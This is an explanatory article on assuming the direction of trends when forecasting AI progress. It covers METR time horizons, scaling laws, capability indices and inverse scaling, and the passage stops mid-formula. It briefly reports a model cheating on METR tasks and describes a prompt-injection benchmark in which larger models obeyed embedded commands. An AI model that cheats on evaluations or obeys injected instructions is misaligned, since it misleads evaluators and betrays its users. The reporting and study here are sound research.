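# Directional priors in forecasts of AI progress: when assuming the direction of a trend helps

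## What a directional prior is, and the trends it is applied to

A directional prior is an assumption, made before fitting any data, about which way one quantity moves when another changes. It leaves the size of the effect open. The word "prior" comes from Bayesian statistics, where it means what a person believes before seeing the evidence. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) routinely assume that more computing power makes models better and that the price of a given level of performance falls over time. Such assumptions matter a good deal in this field because most of the data series that forecasters extrapolate go back only a few years, and the newest points are often the noisiest.

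On January 14, 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted the time horizon AI would reach on software tasks by the end of the year. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes with a given probability, usually 50%. The longest horizon METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had published was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra (2026) recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the horizon had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which pointed to somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Recent models hinted at a faster pace, so she chose a median of 24 hours. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours, triple the longest horizon at the time, and her 80th was about 40.

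Within weeks METR put the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66. Only 19 tasks in the suite took people more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of those at least some of the time, so few tasks remained that could distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. In March Cotra raised her guess for the end of the year to over 100 hours, more than four times her guess from less than two months earlier, though she never had reason to doubt the direction of the trend.

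Most of that uncertainty comes from the choice of rate. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the horizon's doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Starting from five hours at Opus 4.5's release, roughly thirteen months before the end of 2026, those three rates give about 18, 22 and 38 hours by the end of that year. All three are increases, but the largest is about twice the smallest.

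### Directions, shapes and constraints

A relationship is monotone if it only rises or stays level, or only falls or stays level. Scores of 40, 55, 55 and 63 are monotone, but they would not be if the third score were 52. Monotonicity doesn't specify the pace of change. A concave curve has gains that shrink, as when equal additions of computing power lift a score from 40 to 55, then 63, then 67. A convex curve has gains that grow, as in 5, 10, 20 and 40 hours. Monotonicity, concavity and convexity are all shape constraints, which are rules that a forecaster imposes on a fitted curve while the data determine the rest of the curve. A directional prior assumes only monotonicity, so concavity or convexity must be justified separately.

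When the units are doubtful, a claim about a trend's direction is also more robust than one about its curvature. Rescaling the vertical axis while keeping the order of the scores leaves a rising curve rising, but can make a concave curve convex. This matters for AI because, as Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*, nobody has a scale of AI capability on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement.

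A constraint can be hard, ruling out violations, or soft, penalizing them or treating them as improbable. Suppose a model scores 60 and its successor, trained with more computing power, scores 58, while the forecaster believes that more computing power cannot hurt. Isotonic regression imposes a hard constraint by finding the least-squares fit among all curves that never fall (or never rise), and here it assigns both models 59. A soft version might add a penalty to the squared error equal to the square of any drop in the curve. The best fit is then about 59.3 for the first model and 58.7 for the second, which keeps part of the drop. A Bayesian forecaster can do something similar by giving a falling curve a small prior probability, say 5%, so that enough contrary data can overturn the assumption that the curve does not fall.

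The drop from 60 to 58 is a small example of a contrary trend, a recent trend that runs against the direction the forecaster expects. Many charts of AI progress cannot show one because they plot a frontier series, which is the best result achieved so far at each date. If the record is 60, it stays at 60 when a new model gets 58. A forecaster who predicts that such a line will not fall is certain to be right, but learns nothing from this about whether newer or larger models are better.

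### Computing power and scaling laws

Training compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. The research organisation Epoch AI tracks it, and its *AI scaling* states the field's main directional prior, that more compute, power and data have "consistently led to better performance". The supply of compute is still growing fast in late 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, and that the record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months. These figures measure the compute available to companies, and training is only one use of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025.

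Scaling laws connect compute to results. In their usual form they are power laws,

L = a · C^(−b)

where L is the model's error at predicting text, C is training compute, and a and b are positive constants estimated from smaller models. With b = 0.05, an illustrative value, ten times the compute multiplies the error by 0.89. The directional prior here is the minus sign in the exponent. The size of b is what the data have to supply, and a small mistake in it grows large when someone extrapolates over several factors of ten. A close relative is the learning curve, which plots a model's error against the amount of training data.

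But a reader cannot infer what a model can do from its error rate at predicting text, so forecasters turn to measures such as the time horizon.

### How METR builds the time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The researchers assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take people from about a second to 30 hours. Skilled professionals with an average of about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks, making more than 800 timed attempts that totalled 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, except for 21 tasks whose length the researchers had to estimate.

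AI agents then attempted each task about eight times, and METR marked each attempt as a success or a failure. For each agent the researchers fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, σ is the logistic function, and h and β are the two numbers to be fitted. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The constant β sets how steeply success drops as tasks get longer. With natural logarithms and β = 1, an agent with a 60-minute horizon has a predicted success rate of 80% on a 15-minute task and 20% on a four-hour one. Kwa and colleagues measured a similar gap in real systems, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

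METR models AI success as a logistic function of task length, which can only rise or only fall, so it assumes a direction before it plots progress over time. The assumption seems sound overall, though Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI was nearly flat across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes.

The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date. Kwa and colleagues got a doubling time of 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240). The horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025.

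According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of tasks and does not mean that the AI works for two hours. The tasks are also tidier than most paid work, with success criteria that a program can check. In May 2026, METR added a warning to the same page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the suite then in use. At that end of the scale, the estimate for a single model can depend heavily on how its runs are scored. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 was about 11 hours if runs in which the model cheated counted as failures, 71 hours if METR left them out, and more than 270 if they counted as successes. METR called none of the three robust. The growth rate is more robust than the individual estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon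 trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that varying the treatment of human times changed doubling times by less than 10%, while a plausible systematic error in those times shifted horizons by a factor of 2.3.

In November 2026 METR published measurements using longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The report's full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure", and the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A work week is about 40 hours, which is close to the top of Cotra's January range and well below her March guess, but the comparison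 is loose because the tasks changed.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index and the price of running a model

The time horizon is based on one family of tasks, while Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single scale. School exams can be combined in a similar way. A strong pupil's mark on a hard paper and a weaker pupil's mark on an easy one can share a scale if enough pupils sat both papers. The index has used a Bayesian model since 2026, and *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains that this gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

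In November 2026, the record on the overall index was 174, held by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that this was above the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra. Astra had scored 166, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 164. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that Astra scored 170 on mathematics, a record at the time, but only 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 had 167. The assumption that later models are better therefore held for the overall index but not for software engineering.

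The price of running a model is usually measured as the cost of a fixed level of performance over time. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that this price is falling faster for AI than it has for any other transformative technology. This trend doesn't guarantee a smaller bill for a customer who always buys the newest and strongest model, because the level of performance they buy isn't fixed.

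### Logarithms, Moore's law and Wright's law

On a linear axis, METR's record from 2 seconds to 110 minutes looks nearly flat until it rises steeply at the end. In base-2 logarithms of seconds it runs from 1 to 12.7, and each unit is one doubling. Growth by a constant percentage becomes a straight line whose slope gives both the direction of the trend (its sign) and the rate (its size). For example, the sequence 5, 10, 20, 40 is convex in hours but straight in logarithms. Logarithms also suit multiplicative errors. The interval around Opus 4.6's 12 hours, 5.3 to 66 hours, extends about 7 hours below the estimate and 54 above it, but the two sides are much less uneven as ratios, about 2.3 and 5.5.

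Two older regularities in technology have the same form. Moore's law, after the engineer Gordon Moore, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years:

N(t) = N(0) · 2^(t/2), with t in years.

Wright's law, or the experience curve, is the pattern in which cost falls by a steady percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. Theodore Wright described it for aircraft in 1936:

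K(x) = K(1) · x^(−b)

where x is the number of units made so far and K(x) the cost of the latest one. If b is 0.32, each doubling cuts cost by 20%, so a first unit at $100 leads to $80 for the second and $64 for the fourth.

Moore's law and Wright's law are hard to tell apart while production grows exponentially. If cumulative output doubles every year, a 20% fall in cost per doubling is also a 20% fall per year. Their predictions differ when production stalls, because Moore's law extrapolates over time and has costs still falling, while Wright's formula has them stop. A forecaster who assumes only that "costs fall" has therefore not specified whether they fall with time or with output.

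### Accuracy or plausibility

A curve that rises as expected looks reasonable whether or not it predicts anything. To test its predictions, a forecaster needs a held-out test, which scores a method on data that was not used to fit it. Kwa and colleagues ran a related check and found that the 2023–2025 trend, with their shortest tasks excluded, agreed with the record since 2019.

The common score for yes-or-no events is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Forecasts of quantities can be scored with MdAPE, the median absolute percentage error. If the 2026 horizon had ended at exactly 40 hours, Cotra's forecast of 24 would have been off by 40%. Using the median keeps one very large error from dominating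 the score. Errors of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 900% have a mean of 200% but a median of 30%. A forecast of a positive quantity can be at most 100% too low but can be too high without limit, so percentage errors favor forecasters who guess low.

A directional prior may make forecasts more plausible without making them more accurate. A hard constraint that a curve must rise has no effect if the curve fitted without it already rises. It can improve accuracy only when sparse or noisy data would otherwise produce a false decline, and it can reduce accuracy only when the decline is real.

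We cannot yet tell from AI forecasts alone whether assuming a trend's direction helps. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviewed predictions of when AI will match people at most economically valuable work. It found that surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models had all moved toward earlier dates, but that the wording of a question could shift an estimate by 10 to 15 years. It also found that the field lacks resolved forecasts with which to check anyone's calibration.

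The evidence therefore has to come largely from three other sources. The first is constrained regression, where a statistician can fit the same data with and without the rule and score both fits on held-out points. The second is expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting estimates or judgements from specialists. It is relevant to where the assumed directions come from and whether specialists judge a trend's direction better than its size. The third is the record of past technology forecasts, where the outcomes are already known, including some for technologies whose costs were expected to fall but rose.

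## Stating the assumed direction precisely

"Capability rises with compute" can mean several things. A forecaster can distinguish them by specifying, for each, the outcome (the quantity that rises or falls), the driver (the quantity that changes it), what stays fixed while the driver changes, and the range over which the claim should hold. Six versions of the claim are common in writing about AI.

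| Claim | Outcome | Driver | Held fixed | Example of a range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same recipe, more training compute | Score on a capability index | Compute in the training run | Algorithms, data, reasoning time | 7 to 65 billion parameters |
| Different companies' models | Score on a capability index | Compute in the training run | Nothing | All large models since 2023 |
| Same model, more reasoning time | Score on a set of tasks | Computation spent per answer | The model and the tasks | 1,000 to 64,000 words of reasoning |
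| Best model to date | Highest score so far | Calendar time | The scale | 2023 to 2026 |
| Price of a fixed capability | Lowest price of reaching a chosen score | Calendar time | The score | The years since a model first reached it |
| Cost of a frontier task | Price of having the best current model finish a hard task | Calendar time | Only that the task is near the limit of what AI can do | 2023 to 2026 |

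Compute is the driver in only half of these trends. The others describe how the best model to date, the price of a fixed capability and the cost of a frontier task change over time, and compute is one of many things that change over the same period.

### All else equal, and as observed

A directional claim can describe what would happen if only the driver changed (the "all else equal" reading) or the pattern among models that companies have released, which also differ in methods, data and release date (the "as observed" reading). The two readings can have opposite signs.

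Meta's LLaMA family comes close to an all-else-equal test. In February 2023 Meta released four models trained with one recipe, ranging from 7 to 65 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The larger ones took more compute. From smallest to largest, they score 96, 100, 107 and 110 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Llama 2 family, from July 2023, scores 98, 106, 105 and 114. The drop from 106 to 105 contradicts a strict claim that a bigger run never lowers the score, but the 90% interval around each of those two scores is more than 13 points wide, so the drop is poor evidence of a real decline.

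Now take six invented models from two years, with compute in arbitrary units.

| Year | Compute | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 40 |
| 1 | 8 | 43 |
| 1 | 16 | 46 |
| 2 | 1 | 50 |
| 2 | 2 | 53 |
| 2 | 4 | 56 |

Within each year, every doubling of compute adds 3 points, but a straight line fitted to the pooled years has a slope of −1.8 points per doubling. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, happens here because developers found better methods in year 2 and used them on smaller runs.

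A forecaster who is sure that compute helps might require that the pooled curve never fall as compute increases. Isotonic regression on these six points gives a flat line at 48, implying that compute has no effect. The assumption was right within each year, but the forecaster applied it to pooled data in which something else was also changing. Fitting a separate level for each year recovers the 3 points per doubling.

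Which reading someone needs depends on the question. Someone asking what a company would get from the same recipe with ten times the compute needs the all-else-equal effect, while someone guessing which of two released models is better from their training compute alone needs the observed pattern.

That pattern is much less consistent. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 4.6 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP, the arithmetic steps used to measure compute) to train Grok 3, and that Anthropic used about 3.4 × 10²⁵ for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By these estimates, Grok 3 used more than 13 times as much compute, or 4.6 times as much if Claude's true figure is at the top of its range. Yet Grok 3 scores 139.1 on the index and Claude scores 141.8, though the intervals overlap slightly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also a reasoning model, meaning its developer trained it to work through a problem at length before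 answering, so the two may differ in thinking time as well as in training.

Many companies don't publish their models' training compute. For some of these models, Epoch AI fits a curve linking compute to benchmark scores among models whose compute is known, then reads the missing figure off the curve. Epoch lists GPT-4.1 as a model above 10²⁵ FLOP partly because GPT-4.1 outperformed GPT-4.5. This is a reasonable way to fill a gap in a database, and in tests on models with known compute the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. But anyone who uses these estimates to check whether capability rises with compute will find that it does, partly because the curve assumed it.

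### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. They score 137.6 and 150.0 on the index. GPT-5's score has no interval because it is one of the two values that fix the scale, but the upper bound of GPT-4.5's interval is 139.4, so the gap is clearly real.

GPT-4.5's training compute is uncertain. Epoch AI lists 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a figure that appears to come from benchmark scores. Another Epoch AI estimate is based on hardware, with 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days, or 86 million to 396 million chip-hours. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and if a large run gets a third of that, the total is roughly 1 to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow puts GPT-4.5's pre-training compute at ten times GPT-4's, or about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which fits the hardware estimate. The hardware estimate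 is better for this purpose because it doesn't depend on how well GPT-4.5 performed.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives no exact figure for GPT-5's training compute but concludes that GPT-4.5 very likely used more. OpenAI had previously scaled training compute by around 100 times with each whole-numbered GPT, and according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, continuing that pattern would have taken 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-5.

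The explanation is how developers divide training between two stages. Pre-training teaches a model to predict text, and post-training then shapes it with chosen examples, feedback and practice problems. Until recently most language models got about 100 times more pre-training than post-training. Around September 2024 researchers found ways to make much more post-training useful, and Epoch AI estimates that these could cut the pre-training needed for a given performance roughly tenfold. In its example, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could match one with $200 million of pre-training and the same post-training. The tenfold figure comes from limited data and varies with the benchmark.

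OpenAI could in principle have applied the new post-training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose not to because that would have required more experiments, data and time, and it faced pressure from competitors, especially Anthropic in coding. So OpenAI made GPT-5 a smaller model and gave it as much post-training as it could.

None of this refutes the all-else-equal claim, since OpenAI changed the recipe. GPT-4.5 is mild evidence for the claim. When tmychow extrapolated from Meta's Llama 3 models, GPT-4.5 performed on or above the trend expected for its pre-training compute. This is a loose check because methods improved during the nearly two years between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5.

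The sign also depends on what the driver includes. All of these figures are for the final training run. If the driver is all the compute that went into developing the model, including experiments, GPT-5 probably took more than GPT-4.5, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. Even for a single run, it can be unclear what to count, such as whether a small model's total should include the compute of a large model that wrote its training data.

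### Separating compute from better methods

If a later model can be better with less compute, a forecaster would want to know how much past progress came from compute and how much from everything else. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) presents one way to separate the two. The method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index also comes from this paper.

They first put models and benchmarks on one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

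score = σ(α · (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how sharply scores rise around that difficulty, and σ is the same S-shaped function that METR uses for time horizons. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The fit uses neither dates nor compute, so any rise in capability with either of them is not built into the formula.

Compute comes in afterwards:

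C = k · log F + b

Here F is training compute, k is the gain from more of it, and b is the quality of the recipe. Companies tend to scale up and improve their methods at the same time, so fitting this line to all models at once would mix the two effects. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated k only within families that share a recipe (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each) and got an average of 0.168. They then subtracted k · log F from each model's capability to get its b, which rose by 0.297 a year among leading models.

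Better methods have been cutting the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

The direction is much more certain than the number. All three families gave a positive k, but it was 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1, compared with 0.18 and 0.20 for the older two. A smaller k means that compute explains less of the progress and methods explain more. The estimated gain from methods is 20 times a year for LLaMA 3.1 and 5 and 4 times a year for the others. With the error in each estimate included, the range is 1 to 50 times a year. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure but saw no strong reason to exclude it. They also had to assume that k is the same at every scale and date because they lacked the data to test this.

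On their scale GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, 2.65. Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-5's run used half as much compute as GPT-4.5's. Halving compute lowers the score by 0.12, so b must have risen by about 0.68, which is more than two years of average progress in just over five months. Some of that rise comes from comparing these two models, because GPT-4.5 wasn't a reasoning model and OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 had already reached 2.28 and 2.51. "Algorithmic progress" is also too narrow a name for b, which is a residual that includes better data and longer thinking at answer time as well as better algorithms.

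### The best model so far

A frontier series cannot fall, because each day's value is the larger of two numbers:

frontier today = the larger of (yesterday's frontier, today's best new score)

Isotonic regression, which forces a fitted curve to rise, therefore returns the points of such a series unchanged. The pace can still surprise people. Epoch AI fits a line rising 14 index points a year to the record-setting reasoning models since September 2024. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on June 9, 2026. About twenty models came out over the next two months or so without beating it, and by then the line had reached 164.5. The gap was well within the expected scatter, but a long enough plateau would have broken the trend.

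A chart of records leaves out all twenty, as well as any release that scored lower than its predecessor. Google's May 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 143.0, down from 144.6 for the March version. xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta scored 149.2 two months after Grok 4.20 scored 152.1. GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, scored 143.6, which was 18 points below the record, or more than a year's progress at the current rate. Some of these gaps are within measurement error, and a company may well want a cheaper or faster model instead of a stronger one.

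GPT-4.5 shows how charting only overall records can affect claims about compute. Epoch AI counts it as a record among models without reasoning training, but a chart of overall records omits it because o1 had scored higher (142.7) two months earlier. GPT-4.5 was a very large training run with a middling result, so including it would count against the claim that the largest run always produces the best model.

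Poleg's *Frontier training compute* charts the running maximum of estimated training compute since 2010. This series can never correlate negatively with a running maximum of capability, because neither can go down. The two maximums may also come from different models. According to Epoch AI, in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most models with leading scores used less than three times GPT-4's compute, while the compute used in the largest runs grew fivefold a year.

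A record taken from noisy scores tends to be too high, since a lucky measurement sets the record and stays there. The guarantee that a record never falls also holds only within one version of the scale. Epoch AI fits its index to all models jointly, so old scores can shift when new results arrive, and a record published one month may be lower in the next month's edition.

### Reasoning time and prices

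The claim that a model does better with more time to reason looks like the cleanest of the six, because one can hold the model fixed. OpenAI's Pro models, which spend more computation on each answer, allow a rough check. On the index, the Pro version beats the standard one for o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, by 0.3 to 3 points. Each gap is within the uncertainty of the scores, but if the two versions were equally likely to score higher, Pro would win all five comparisons only about 3% of the time. Researchers have also found particular tasks on which longer thinking hurts performance, and an index average can hide these.

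The price of a fixed capability can be defined in two ways. The lowest price *so far* for a model that reaches a given score is another running record, so it cannot rise. The lowest price *today* can rise if the company selling the cheapest adequate model withdraws it or charges more. Assuming a direction is therefore useful only for today's price, and the price records of other technologies give some reason for caution about assuming that it will fall.

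The cost of a frontier task can rise even while the price per word of output falls. If that price halves while the best model writes ten times as many words on its hardest jobs, those jobs cost five times as much. "AI is getting cheaper" and "AI is getting more expensive" can therefore both be true in the same year, the first about the price per word and the second about the cost per job.

| Claim | True by construction or empirical? | What would refute it |
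|---|---|---|
| Same recipe, more training compute | Empirical | A larger run of the same recipe scoring lower by more than measurement error |
| Different companies' models | Empirical, but partly built in where compute comes from scores | Models with larger runs scoring lower, using compute figures from hardware or disclosure |
| Same model, more reasoning time | Empirical | The same model doing worse on the same tasks with a larger allowance |
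| Best model to date | By construction | Nothing, on a fixed scale; only the pace can fail |
| Price of a fixed capability | By construction for the lowest price so far, empirical for the price today | A rise in the lowest price now on offer |
| Cost of a frontier task | Empirical, and the direction is open | A change against whichever direction the forecaster chose |

### A checklist for wording the assumption

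A usable version of the compute assumption might read: "Among models that one company trains with the same recipe, the index score does not fall, beyond measurement error, as the final training run grows from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP." Writing it requires deciding which models to compare, which score to use, how much error to allow, and what range of compute to cover.

1. Name the outcome, and the version of the scale if it gets refitted.
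2. Say where the driver stops. Does it include experiments, post-training, data written by another model, or computation at answer time?
3. Check where the driver's figures come from, and drop any that someone inferred from the outcome.
4. List what stays fixed. If nothing does, write "as observed".
5. Give the range, and mark any part of it that lies beyond the data.
6. Choose between "never falls" and "usually rises". One solid counterexample sinks the strict version, while the loose one needs a count of cases.
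7. Decide which models count before looking at their scores, and keep the ones that set no record.
8. Write down a result, with its size, that would make you drop the assumption. If you can't think of one, you have probably written a definition.

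## Where more compute, data or reasoning made AI models worse

Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-5 can't isolate the effect of compute, because OpenAI changed the recipe between the two. Controlled experiments, which isolate such effects better, have varied the amount of training data, the size of the model or the length of its reasoning while keeping most other things fixed. Researchers counted how often performance got worse and found reversals in all three cases. For forecasting, it matters whether a reversal is lasting, meaning the decline continues to the largest scale tested, or local, meaning performance recovers at larger scales. Some declines are caused by the metric and disappear when researchers change the scoring or the format of the test.

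### Training data

*LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) presents a database of learning curves for 28 learning methods, from decision trees to small neural networks, on 265 datasets of tabular data. The training sets start at 16 examples and grow by about 9% a step, and each point on a curve averages 25 runs on different splits of the data. A curve counts as non-monotone if its error at some training size is significantly higher than at a smaller one. Comparing many pairs of sizes will turn up some differences by luck, so the usual 5% significance threshold is divided by the number of pairs. For a curve with 50 sizes, which has 1,225 pairs, the threshold is about 0.004%.

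Even so, 11.1% of the curves on a curated set of 72 datasets were not monotone, or 14.3% including those whose gains did not shrink steadily. The true figures may be somewhat lower, since the test can wrongly flag up to 5% of curves. An earlier version of the database, with a quarter as many training sizes, had a rate of 5.1%, so a forecaster who sees only a few points on a curve could easily miss a reversal.

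The share of ill-behaved learning curves depends heavily on the method. It was 1.5% for decision trees and 1.9% for gradient boosting, compared with 27.9% for neural networks and 58.1% for one type of support vector machine. Standardizing the inputs largely fixed the neural networks, but it only brought the overall non-monotone rate down to 9.2%. On 4.4% of curves, the error rose to a peak and then fell again, so the reversal was local. On 7.1%, the error at the largest training size was still significantly above an earlier value. Those reversals look lasting, although some might recover with more data than the datasets contain.

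Peaks have a well-understood cause in simple models. When a linear regression has about as many examples as coefficients, the fit must pass through nearly every point, noise included, and the coefficients can become very large. One illustrative setup has 20 independent, normally distributed features, noise with variance 1, and true coefficients whose squares sum to 1. When there are too few examples to determine the coefficients, the regression uses the smallest ones that fit.

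| Training examples | Expected squared error beyond the noise |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.6 |
| 15 | 4.0 |
| 18 | 18.1 |
| 30 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 0.25 |

Using ten examples here gives worse results than using none, and you need more than 40 to do better than with none. Yan and colleagues found the same pattern in real data with a related method, linear discriminant analysis. Its error peaked when the number of examples roughly equalled the number of features.

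More data can also make models worse outside such peaks. *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity* (Loog, Viering and Mey, 2019) proved that standard methods that minimize the error on their training data can get worse with more data at any sample size. The result concerns the average over all the training sets one might draw, so an unlucky draw can't explain it. Statistical theory usually guarantees only an upper bound on the error, and the error can rise while the bound falls. But *Risk-Monotonicity in Statistical Learning* (2020) showed that a learning method can guarantee that its expected error never rises, without slowing the rate at which that error approaches its minimum. The failure is therefore avoidable and depends on the learning method.

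None of these experiments involved language models, and Yan and colleagues used each method's default settings. The 11.1% is a rough guide to how often the assumption fails in ordinary statistical learning.

### Model size

Inverse scaling means that performance on a task falls as models get larger. In *Inverse Scaling* (2023), McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues describe the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find such tasks. They ran 99 submissions on series of language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind whose training compute ranged from 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP, and kept some of the models private so that entrants could not tune a task to them. Eleven submissions won prizes. People agreed with the intended answers on at least 98% of the examples sampled from each winning task, so the questions were fair. This 11-in-99 rate doesn't measure how common inverse scaling is, though, because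 the entrants were all looking for failures.

McKenzie and colleagues sorted the winning tasks by likely cause. In some, the model has memorized something that conflicts with its instructions. Memo Trap asks for a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in the word "heavy", and larger models more often wrote "fonder". In others, the wrong answer is a common human error, such as a mistake in logic, which models reproduce more closely as they get better at imitating human text. Some tasks include examples that are correct but misleading. The rest contain an easier question that distracts from the intended one. NeQA asks what a beagle is *not* a type of, and offers "dog" and "pigeon". Small models answer roughly at random, while a larger model that has learned the association but misses the negation consistently picks "dog".

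If that explanation is right, a model large enough to handle the negation should do well again. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested this with Google's PaLM models, the largest of which took about five times as much compute to train as any model in the contest. As the models grew, performance fell and then rose on six of the eleven tasks, a pattern known as U-shaped scaling. It rose throughout on one task and kept falling on the other four, but adding a single solved example to the prompt made all four U-shaped or flat. The recovery was often partial, and on several tasks the largest model still scored close to or below the smallest.

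The Prompt Injection task tests whether a model repeats a command inside a piece of text instead of obeying it. Models improved up to about 10²¹ FLOP and then got worse, as the larger ones began to obey the command. A forecaster who fitted a rising curve to the smaller models would have predicted the wrong direction for the larger ones.

Newer models no longer struggle with most of these tasks. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini on nine of them. All three scored above 98% on Modus Tollens, a logic task on which the largest models in most of the earlier series had scored near zero. The right answer on that task is always "Yes", so a model that always gives the same answer scores either 0% or 100%, which exaggerates both the decline and the recovery. The decline on Memo Trap lasted longer. GPT-4 did worse on it than every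 GPT-3 model, and Claude Sonnet 4 lost accuracy when it used extended reasoning. Most of the declines in the contest therefore held only over a limited range of models, although the newer models also had much more post-training, so size alone may not explain the recovery.

Inverse scaling has since appeared in tests not designed to produce it. In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) gave 29,386 questions from eight standard benchmarks to 19 models that take both images and text. The models came from four families and had reasoning modes switched off. The researchers compared every smaller model with every larger one in its family on each category of question. They counted a reversal when a category had at least 20 questions and the smaller model answered at least five more of them correctly than the larger one.

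Such reversals, where a larger model did worse than a smaller one, occurred in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. The rate was 14.4% on BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception, but only 1.5% on a benchmark of diagrams. Some gaps were very large. On questions about particle motion, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 got 95.1% and the 27-billion one got 51.2%. On jigsaw puzzles, a Qwen3-VL model with 4 billion parameters scored 84%, against 60% for one with 30 billion. The 30-billion model uses only 3 billion of its parameters at a time, so it's debatable which model is bigger, but a conventional 32-billion-parameter model in the same family also scored 22 points below the 4-billion one. Excluding all models that use only some of their parameters at a time left 193 reversals.

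Many of the 375 reversals could be noise. Only 133 are individually significant at the 5% level, and a test at that level could flag up to about 520 of the 10,434 comparisons by chance if the two models in every pair were equally good. The better evidence that some reversals are real is that the largest gaps were so big and that 13 categories showed reversals in at least three of the four families. In 87% of the affected combinations of family and category, accuracy moved up and down with model size rather than declining steadily.

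*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) counted individual problems instead of categories. Smaller models did better than larger ones on 115 of 1,485 problems (7.7%) from standard text benchmarks. The rate ranged from 3.9% on science and mathematics questions to 11.3% on yes-or-no reading questions. As the paper's title indicates, limiting the length of answers can change which model does better, so part of the smaller models' advantage comes from the prompt.

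### Pretraining loss and downstream tasks

Scaling laws predict a model's error on text, known as its pretraining loss, much more reliably than its scores on downstream tasks such as answering questions. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested a range of models in 2024. They checked whether scores followed the usual formula,

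y = a · e^(c·x) + b

where y is the task score, x is a measure of text-prediction error, and a, b and c are constants to be fitted.

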